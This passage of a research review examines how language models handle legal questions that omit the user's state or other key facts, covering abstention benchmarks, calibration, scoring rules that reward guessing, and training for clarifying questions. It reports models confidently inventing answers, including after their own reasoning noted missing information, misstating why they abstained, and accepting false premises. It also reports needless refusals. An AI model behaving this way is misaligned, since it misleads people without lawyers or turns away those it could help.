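Six of the ten models were general language models, mostly cheaper versions of the ones behind popular assistants. The other four were decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. The table shows five of the ten, and its last column is calculated from Demir's figures.

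| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Share of "none" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% | 77% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% | 55% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% | 92% |

The general models rarely abstained without reason, but most of them picked a wrong holding in more than half of the cases where they should have abstained. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, did so in 86 percent of them. Jev was the most cautious of the ten, but it also rejected a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

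In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence in its answers. When no holding was right, it still picked one 60 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 91 percent. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Rejecting every answer below 90 percent confidence removed many of the wrong picks. But a developer can find the right cutoff only by testing the model on questions with known answers, and a user who sees "85 percent" has no way to know that the answer probably needs checking.

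The decision models' probabilities were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89 for detecting a missing holding. Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 18 to 9 percent of all questions, but it sent 13 percent to a human reviewer even though the right holding was among the options, up from 3 percent. A law firm may be happy with that trade, but a tenant using an assistant alone has no reviewer to check those questions.

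These rates may not carry over to ordinary conversations. The models had little or no time to reason, and the prompt offered "none" as an explicit choice. A person asking for a supporting case doesn't offer that choice, so models could abstain even less often.

### When part of the law is missing

Retrieval systems often find one part of a rule without the rest, such as the Texas deposit deadline without its forwarding-address condition. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety law, each of which depends on two linked provisions. For example, one provision decides whether a floor counts as "windowless" by comparing its openings with its floor area, but a different decree defines floor area.

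The researchers gave five models both provisions, then only the first. In the second version, the correct option was that the information given could not settle the question, and the researchers told the models in the prompt to choose it if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Correct with both provisions | Recognized that one was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 54% |
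| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 82% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 51% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 84% | 43% |

The models scored within seven points of each other when they had complete evidence, but the gap between the best and the worst was 29 points when a provision was missing. A developer who tested only with complete documents would have had no reason to prefer GPT-4o to Qwen3-32B. Further training on legal text made the two Qwen models better at answering but worse at recognizing when a provision was missing.

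GPT-4o may lead partly because the researchers used it to write the questions. The scoring also counts every substantive answer as a failure, even a correct one from memory. GPT-4o got 67 percent of the questions right without any documents, so some of the answers counted as failures were probably right. A user would be glad to have those answers, though the retrieved text wouldn't support them.

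### Reasoning models and abstention

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this largely on problems with definite solutions, such as mathematics, where a guess may earn a reward and "I can't tell" does not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines how this training affects whether models decline to answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, because they contain a false premise, leave out essential details or have no known answer. None of the datasets is about law, but one includes questions whose answers depend on a country they don't name.

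The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for more information or gave an answer for each possible meaning, so a reply that listed the deposit deadlines for New York, California and Texas would count. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

The main finding was that training for reasoning lowered abstention by an average of 24 percentage points across two pairs of models, or about a third of the original rates. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained in 46 percent of the cases where it should have, compared with 66 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. The model s1.1 abstained in 43 percent, compared with 71 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B. A large drop isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66 percent, close to GPT-4o's 69 percent.

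The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Later studies of open models found the same thing. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) includes a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question omits the initial rate. Models often noted the omission, then made up a rate and gave an exact price. When Qwen3-4B noted that information was missing, it still gave an answer more than 40 percent of the time. Three Qwen3 models handled about half of the unanswerable questions properly, and 70 to 79 percent when given a two-sentence instruction to abstain if necessary.

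In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with versions that had not had reasoning training. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so they could have stopped much earlier. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that even after training on questions with missing information, one Qwen3 model detected the problem in 78 percent of cases but abstained in only 64 percent.

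These are mostly small or older models. For larger commercial ones the evidence is mixed. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort. But the newest models are much better at declining factual questions they can't answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. In November 2025 the lowest rate was 26 percent, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

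The company removed easy questions between the two versions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, though that change probably didn't make the test easier. The results combine all six fields and don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they show that a capable model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The payphone question poses a different problem because it omits a rate that no amount of knowledge would supply. A deposit question that names no state also lacks information needed to answer it.

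### A confident answer for the wrong state

Low confidence can reveal that a model hasn't learned a rule, and some models can recognize that a document is missing, but a wrong-jurisdiction answer may involve neither problem. Suppose the Houston tenant doesn't mention Texas, and the model has seen California's deadline many times in training. It gives "21" nearly all of the probability, states 95 percent confidence and repeats the answer in all 16 samples. A search returns a California court page that supports it. Every signal is high and the model has California's rule right, but the tenant needs the Texas rule.

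A calibration test could miss errors that arise when the model doesn't know which state a user lives in. For example, 20 tenants might ask the same question without naming a state, and the model might answer "21 days" with 95 percent confidence each time. If the answer key assumes California, all 20 answers are right and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. But if 8 of the tenants live in California and 12 in Texas or New York, only 40 percent of the same answers are right for the people who asked, and the ECE is 0.55.

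The 2026 legal tests don't establish how often this happens. Demir lists wrong-jurisdiction authority among the kinds of missing authority the study did not cover, and the studies by Liao and by Chae and colleagues each scored models on the law of a single jurisdiction.

Repeated sampling would help if the answers scattered among the three states' deadlines. But *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty. If eight answers gave 21 days, four gave 30 and four gave 14, the model might not have learned the Texas rule, or it might have learned all three rules but be unable to tell which state the tenant means. The model should abstain or search in the first case and ask a clarifying question in the second.

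When a model's answers about a deadline vary, software could try to find out whether the 
question lacks a state or the model doesn't know the rule by adding "in Texas" and sampling again. If the answers settle on 30 days, the question probably needed a state. If they still vary, the model probably doesn't know the rule. The same check could also expose the problem with the confident answer of 21 days, because an answer about a deadline that varies by state should name the state.

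## Whether models can learn to flag an unknown jurisdiction

Adding "in Texas" to the question and sampling again requires software outside the model. It would be simpler if the model asked "Which state is the home in?" before giving a number. Researchers have trained and prompted models to decline questions and to name missing information, with some success. But no published experiment appears to train a model on questions that lack a jurisdiction, so the evidence that models could learn to flag the omission is indirect.

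### What a useful flag does

The model first has to recognize that the answer depends on location. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for comparing models across languages, sorts its questions by whether the same question could have different correct answers in different regions because local rules differ. That test would work here too. Questions about tax thresholds, legal ages and deposit deadlines pass it, but "When did California become a state?" does not, because its answer is the same everywhere.

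Next, the model has to notice when the place is missing or unclear. A tenant who mentions Houston has given the place. Someone who says they work from Pennsylvania for an office in New York has named two, and the model must work out which one matters for the question.

A model that recognizes the jurisdiction is unknown can ask for it, state the scope of its answer, or answer for several places. Wang and Suresh, who measured which country's rules models assume, recommend asking or giving a short scope warning. If the model assumes a country, they want it to say so at the start of the answer. Listing each state's rules works well for three states but badly for fifty. A scope statement suits a product that can't hold a conversation, such as a summary above search results.

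A disclaimer attached to every answer doesn't show that a model has recognized an unknown jurisdiction, because it appears whether or not the user names a place. Evaluations can still reward it. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) graded replies to real questions from chat logs. Under one criterion, a reply fails if it gives guidance without suitable disclaimers or referrals to a professional. Under another, a reply fails if it assumes American laws or institutions when the question gives no sign of a place. A reply that gives California's deadline and recommends a lawyer could pass the first and fail the second.

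GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed the second criterion in about 9 percent of replies without web search and 13 percent with it. Only Gemini improved significantly when it could search. The rate for legal questions alone is probably higher, because only 247 of the 3,077 questions in the dataset concern law, and some of the others, such as one about foods high in protein, hardly depend on location. A language model graded the replies, and it caught 75 percent of the failures in a check against human labels.

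A developer can also design the product to ask for a location. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that makes every user select a location and then asks about other missing facts. This ensures that the question is always asked, but it is also put to people who have already given their location, and a remote worker who selects their home state may get the wrong tax rule. A model that had learned to flag an unknown jurisdiction would ask only when the answer depended on location, and would ask for the location that determines which law applies.

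### Why guessing scores well

Developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" and "Which state?" therefore score the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The paper argues that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

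Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if its expected score is above zero. Multiplying that score by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper gives 2, apparently a slip), and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

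The rule gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't specify p. A model that is 95 percent sure of "21 days" will answer the Houston tenant at any of these thresholds. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover missing context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about mobile phones. They judge an answer only by the prompt and the response, so "21 days" may not count as an error. For legal questions, p has to be the chance that the answer is right for the person asking.

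### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a tenant asks about a deposit without naming a state. From the rest of the conversation, the assistant estimates a 50 percent chance that the home is in California, 30 percent for Texas and 20 percent for New York. It can state all three rules correctly, and the threshold is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering "21 days", the California rule, is right half the time, for an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Abstaining scores 0. If the assistant asks for the state first, it can answer correctly in every case and score 1, minus any penalty for asking.

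One way to set the penalty for asking is to use the share of people who give up. If one tenant in ten left without an answer when asked for their state, the penalty would be 0.1 points and asking would score 0.9.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. The expected score for any answer can be rewritten as (p − t)/(1 − t). Let m be the chance of the most likely state, a the chance that the model has the rule right once it knows the state, and c the cost of asking. A guess is right with probability m × a (ignoring lucky matches between states), and an answer after asking is right with probability a. Asking therefore beats guessing when:

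c < a(1 − m)/(1 − t)

The right-hand side grows as the state becomes less certain and as the penalty for errors rises. Asking also has to beat abstaining, which requires (a − t)/(1 − t) to be greater than c. The table uses a threshold t of 0.75 and a penalty c of 0.1 for asking.

| Situation | Answer "21 days" | Abstain | Ask, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State uncertain (50/30/20), all three rules known | −1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
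| Earlier messages make California 98% likely, rules known | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| State uncertain, only a 70% chance of having a state's rule right | −1.60 | 0 | −0.30 |

In the second case, the question isn't quite worth asking, because the assistant would bother 98 Californians to help two other people. In the third, knowing the tenant's state wouldn't help because the model doesn't know the law well enough, so it should search or abstain.

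Ordinary benchmark scoring reverses the first case. The guess would earn 0.5 points on average, and the clarifying question would earn zero on a test that allows only one reply.

A reply that listed all three deadlines would work about as well as asking for the jurisdiction, as long as the tenant read the right line. A reply of "In California, 21 days" would help only half of the tenants, but it would give the others a reason not to rely on it.

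Using a single penalty for every error is a simplification. A Texan who believes "21 days" would suffer little harm, but a New Yorker could lose part of the deposit. If the penalty for the New Yorker's error were 20 points instead of 3, even a small chance that the home was in New York would justify asking where it was. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the product and the user.

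### Reward models for legal answers

A reward model scores another model's answers. Developers use these scores to train assistants or to choose the best of several drafts. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer legal answers that their sources support, and refusals when the sources aren't sufficient.

The dataset started with 100 expert-written questions based on the Criminal Charge Book of Victoria, Australia. Each question came with sets of ten passages, and only some sets included the passage with the answer. Four language models wrote replies, and another labelled them. This produced 1,220 pairs of a better and a worse reply. When the passage with the answer was missing, the better reply was always the one that refused to answer.

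Before training, Ministral-8B preferred the better reply in 59.3 percent of the legal test pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After training on the legal pairs and a set of general ones, it preferred the better reply in 84.9 percent, a gain of 25.6 points. The gain was only 6.7 points until the researchers rewrote some replies to make their lengths more even. Before the rewriting, when the key passage was missing, refusals averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected answers about 104, so a model could learn to judge replies by their length instead of by whether the text supported them. The researchers seem to have rewritten the test pairs in the same way, so familiarity with the rewritten style may explain part of the gain.

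Franzone and colleagues then tested models on 500 of the yes-or-no questions on American housing statutes that Zheng and colleagues had compiled. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose 16.2 points, from 54.2 to 70.4 percent, although the only law in its training was Victorian criminal law. Much of the gain came from reducing its bias toward "Yes". Before training, the model almost always preferred that answer, so it was right on every question where the answer was yes and on 0.3 percent of those where it was no. After training, it was right on 61 and 74 percent, respectively. Two Qwen models given the same training gained less than 3 points.

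The housing result also provides no evidence about abstention, because each question came with the relevant statute and the model could only answer yes or no.

These reward models only score answers, and Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether an assistant trained with those scores would write better ones. The method is also weak when a question doesn't name a jurisdiction. If a tenant doesn't name a state and the search returns California's statute, the passage fully supports "21 days", so the labelling rules would favour that answer over a refusal. Training on such pairs could make wrong-jurisdiction answers more common unless some pairs also penalized answers that assume a state.

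### Training a model to say what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) came closer to training the behaviour a tenant needs. They wanted a model to decline questions that are clear in meaning but lack necessary information, and to say what is missing. One example asks for the value of x² + y without defining y, much as a tenant might ask about a deposit without naming the state.

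They began with Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, and had it learn from 4,600 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When a question lacked information, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly naming the gap earned another 0.7. When a question was complete, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" lost a point. (The model could also earn a point for following the required format.)

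| Result on the researchers' own test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined questions that lacked an answer | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Declined and correctly named the problem | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| Declined questions it should have answered | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Answered complete questions correctly | 48.8% | 57.2% |

Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model declined 82 percent of the unanswerable questions but also 36 percent of the answerable ones.

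The scoring still rates a wrong answer to a complete question above "I don't know". A model trained this way might learn to ask for a missing state, but the training would give it no incentive to admit that it didn't know the Texas rule. Creating that incentive requires something like the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose.

Prompting produced much of the same improvement. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained 3B model declined 59 percent of the unanswerable questions and named the problem in 44 percent. A 32B model with examples named it in 60 percent, more often than the small trained model. Liang and colleagues excluded test material they considered deliberately vague or heavily underspecified, so their results may not extend to the short, incomplete questions people ask about their rent.

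### Trained abstention against a confidence filter

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. It scored answers with the rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by (1 − t), which leads to the same decisions as the original rule.

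The simple filter prompted the original model to judge whether its own answer was true, converted the response to a calibrated probability, and showed the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. A second filter, the learned selector, used a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The third approach used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to answer or abstain. The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. For reinforcement learning, it shows the best-scoring of four versions.

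| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among those | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The reinforcement-learning model also answered more than the filter, but it scored lower overall. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions it answered by only about 2 percentage points, so it lost points on answers it should have withheld.

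Terven and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training compares each reply with others to the same question. If all of the replies attempt an answer, a higher threshold lowers every score equally, and the comparison cancels out the effect. Their comparisons of training methods were inconclusive, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can't work. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method also failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a new one to correct this.

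A second set of questions, NQ-Open, tested whether the filters still worked on unfamiliar material. Every method in the table scored worse there than a system that always abstained. The filters had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and a legal filter calibrated on one state's questions could fail in the same way on another's. It would also learn any assumption in its training labels. If the answer key marks "21 days" as right whenever the question omits the state, the filter will learn to approve that answer.

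### Asking for caution in the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a complaint in their jurisdiction and is confidently told a year. The experiments, however, used factual questions that were complete as written.

I-CALM is a prompt that requires no retraining. It has the model state its confidence, lists the points for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining) and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. With the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 percent of the questions on PopQA, a test of often obscure facts, down from 97 percent without it. Of the questions it answered, it got 36 percent wrong, down from 53 percent.

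Simply telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain made them answer far fewer questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 percent. For GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage, with 32 percent wrong. I-CALM worked better for the other two models.

The models didn't follow the announced points very closely. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 70 percent likely to be right. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which raised that threshold above 99 percent. The share of wrong answers only went from 42 to 43 percent. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a larger effect, but the model still answered some questions, even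 though no answer could earn more than 1 point. Developers can't assume that a model will apply the threshold written into its prompt.

Some abstention also comes from the format of the question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, although every question had a definite answer. Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

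When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66 percent right. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing would get 50 percent right, and at a threshold of 0.75 a model with a 66 percent chance of being right should abstain. One model also wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Some of the abstention may therefore have reflected real doubt. The models' explanations were less reliable, because at least 94.6 percent of the time they described the question as unanswerable. An assistant's statement that a question lacks information therefore needs checking too.

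### Too many questions, and unhelpful ones

A model that flags too readily wastes people's time and turns away some it could have helped. Wang and Suresh point out that frequent clarifying questions can especially burden newcomers and international students, who may not know the local legal terms. Answers that cover many countries are also hard to read.

For location alone, a bias towards asking may still be reasonable. Suppose 100 tenants ask about deposits, 80 name their state, and the other 20 are as hard to place as those in the first row of the earlier table. A system that asks all 100 for their state loses 0.1 points on each of the 80 needless questions, or 8 points in total. It gains 38 points on the other 20, because asking scores 1.9 points more than guessing for each tenant. A model that asked only those 20 would avoid the 8-point loss and still gain the 38 points.

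The balance changes when one question leads to several, as it can for a tenant in New York. If each question drives away one person in ten, only 73 of every 100 people remain after three questions. An assistant can limit this loss by asking first for the fact that would change the answer most, and by asking for no more detail than the rule requires. It needs only the state to find a deposit deadline, but it may need a street address to find the minimum wage around Los Angeles, and some people will be reluctant to give one.

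The assistant also has to ask a useful question. *LexPilot* (2026) tested this on Chinese civil cases with details missing. The prompt required models to ask for clarification, so the test measured the quality of their questions, not their willingness to ask. In 26 percent of consultations, the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed in two attempts to ask a relevant question that the client could answer. LegalOne-8B was relatively good at noticing omissions but worse than most general models at asking about them. Failures should be rarer for location, because "Which state is the home in?" is much easier to write than a question about the key fact in a contract dispute.

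### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to testing whether models can learn to flag an unknown jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh left the location out of their prompts but trained no models, and they suggest clarifying questions and scope labels for future work. Ceron and colleagues scored assumptions about the United States but didn't try to remove them through training. Curran and colleagues named the city in every prompt. *PLawBench* (2026) tests whether models can draw out facts that clients omit or conceal, but it doesn't test jurisdiction separately. In *DLawBench* (2026), models interview a client over several turns, but their instructions already specify the legal system.

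A direct test could reuse the housing questions that Zheng and colleagues compiled, because each one belongs to a known state. Researchers would first update the answers and compare them across states to find out which questions depend on the place. They would then write four versions of each scenario:

- one that names the state;
- one that omits the state, where the answer varies between states;
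- one that omits the state, where every state has the same answer;
- one with clues to two states, such as a home in New Jersey and a landlord in New York.

The model would reply in its own words, since the work on "Unknown" options suggests that a menu of choices would distort the result. If the model asked for the state, a simulated tenant would supply it, and the researchers would grade the final answer against that state's law. They would train the model on some topics and states and test it on others. They would compare it with the untrained model, with and without a one-sentence instruction to ask for the state; a form that always asks for the state; and a model that adds a disclaimer to every answer. They would mainly measure how often each one applied the wrong jurisdiction's law, asked a needless question or refused needlessly.

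If the trained model asked for the state in the second version but not in the first or third, on topics it had not trained on, it would have learned to flag a missing jurisdiction. If it asked every time, it would only have learned to ask by habit, and its questions would be no more informative to the tenant than a disclaimer. The one-sentence instruction might work just as well as training, which is plausible given how much prompting achieved in the work on Abstain-R1. Developers could then skip the training.

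## How people without lawyers use and trust the answers

Asking which state a tenant lives in would give an assistant one missing fact, but people without lawyers often leave out others too. They also have to decide for themselves whether to act on the answer.

### Who asks, and what for

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), but that figure includes all uses. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey about legal problems from December 2025 to January 2026. Of 3,287 respondents, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3 percent) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26 percent among people aged 18 to 24 and 10 percent among those aged 55 to 64. The survey recruited people through Prolific,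 a website that pays them to take part in research, so respondents may be more comfortable with technology than the general public.

Seventy-seven of the chatbot users shared their conversations. They asked about deposits, dismissals, refunds and what to expect in court, and many wanted a letter written or improved. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax, asked for a script for the phone call. Another pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

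The chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6 percent of them relied on the chatbot alone. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9 percent against 44.6 percent), but this doesn't show that chatbots replaced solicitors, because people who can't afford a solicitor may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

Many people also go to court without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026) report in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that 20 million civil cases are filed in American state courts each year, and that about three-quarters involve at least one self-represented (pro se) litigant. They also say that 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013, but they cite a 2010 report, so the figure must be older.

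Self-representation is rarer in federal courts, but it is growing. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the self-represented share of non-prisoner civil cases held steady at about 11 percent for two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025.

### AI-written complaints in federal court

Two recent studies, one by Shah and Levy and the other by Cohen-Sasson (2026, *The New Pro Se*), examined complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, writes that they found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of self-represented litigants' filings, but neither study reports that.

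| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026 | 12,842 complaints from fiscal 2018 to 2025 |
| Who filed them | People with and without lawyers | Self-represented litigants only |
| Method | Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector | A score based on three features of style |
| Result | Flagged 18% of complaints from early 2026 | Flagged a net 13.9% of free-form complaints filed since ChatGPT's release |

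Shah and Levy's 18 percent figure comes from 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. The complaints came from a public archive that relies on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers, and it underrepresents filings by people without lawyers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than 18 percent, but the study doesn't measure it.

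The detector seems to raise few false alarms, since it flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram didn't include legal text, and that AI detectors disproportionately flag people who aren't native English speakers. The 800 complaints are legal text, so they partly answer the first objection, but they are weaker evidence on the second because lawyers probably wrote most of them. They also don't show how many AI-written complaints the detector misses. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing cut another tool's detection rate from 70.3 to 4.6 percent.

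The flagged share rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024 and 10.5 percent in 2025. This trend is more convincing than any single year's figure because it is hard to see why false alarms would increase that fast.

Cohen-Sasson uses a less direct method, scoring complaints for even sentence lengths, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. It flags the complaints that score highest, then subtracts the share that scored as high before ChatGPT. The net share ranges from 10.3 to 15.4 percent depending on the cutoff, but is only 4.3 percent for complaints on the courts' own forms. Cohen-Sasson calls the score a proxy that can't prove AI use in any one complaint. As a check, the paper shows that the flagged share rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but anything that grew steadily over those three years would also have risen in step with them.

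It is also uncertain how much of the rise in self-representation AI caused. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), by Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who work for an AI evaluation company, compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. This rules out causes that affected both groups equally, such as a change in how a district treats people without lawyers. But it doesn't rule out the causes Georgetown Law points to, rising household debt and a retreat in federal consumer and civil rights enforcement, which would increase ordinary lawsuits much more than prisoners' petitions.

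### How a layperson's question differs from a test question

A typical exam question gives the relevant facts in a sensible order and little else. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks therefore measure how well a model reasons after a lawyer has done much of the work. In a survey they cite, federal judges and court clerks reported that self-represented litigants leave out important facts or bury them in long narratives. People may also base a question on a mistaken belief about the law.

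In a small experiment in *LexPilot*, eight law students and eight other students each read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then wrote requests for advice from memory. The law students included 86.6 percent of the key facts and the others 68.1 percent, although their messages were similar in length. People seeking advice will remember their own disputes better than the students remembered strangers' cases, but they may be no better than the students without legal training at knowing which facts matter.

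The researchers also gave three models consultations with essential facts missing. The models' answers mentioned the gap only 4 to 7 percent of the time and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34 to 41 percent of cases.

A mistaken premise in a question can be as damaging as a missing fact. In one question from *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), a British homeowner says the council has refused planning permission for a metal fence and insists on plain timber. GPT-4o accepted that the council could do this and advised the homeowner to comply. A planning lawyer answering the same question wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that those rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the home is somewhere like a conservation area. A homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence that the law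 allowed.

Legal experts who reviewed chatbot conversations for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) also found that the chatbots accepted the user's view of the problem. One wrote that a homeowner facing a foreclosure sale first needs someone to review their finances and consider whether a delay would help, perhaps by giving them time to sell the house for more. The chatbots answered the questions they were asked without finding out what the homeowner needed.

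### The LEXam experiment

Lou and Shin tested part of their argument on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. They used three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, and made the questions harder to read in three ways:

- They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, so that "please select all statements" became "lease select ll statements".
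- They placed 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
- They inserted two scenery sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin present the scores only in charts and don't state how much accuracy fell. With 100 questions, a drop of a few points could easily be due to chance. They describe the experiment as a primer and say they don't mean to draw substantive conclusions from it.

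The experiment shows at most that clutter and misspelling can lower the scores of small, older models. It didn't test the effect of missing facts or false beliefs about the law, which Lou and Shin consider more serious problems. Few people misspell every second word, and descriptions of scenery are easier to ignore than a true but irrelevant story about a landlord's rudeness. Lou and Shin also claim, more broadly, that better benchmark scores could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. Testing that would require giving several generations of models lawyers' and laypeople's versions of the same problem.

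*LexPilot*'s main test provides better evidence about omissions. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on complete and incomplete versions of 432 real cases. Even when the models could ask for the missing facts, their predictions of the verdicts were on average 24 percent worse, in relative terms, than when they had the complete version. A language model played the clients, and real people might have answered the questions better or worse.

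### Whether people trust the answers

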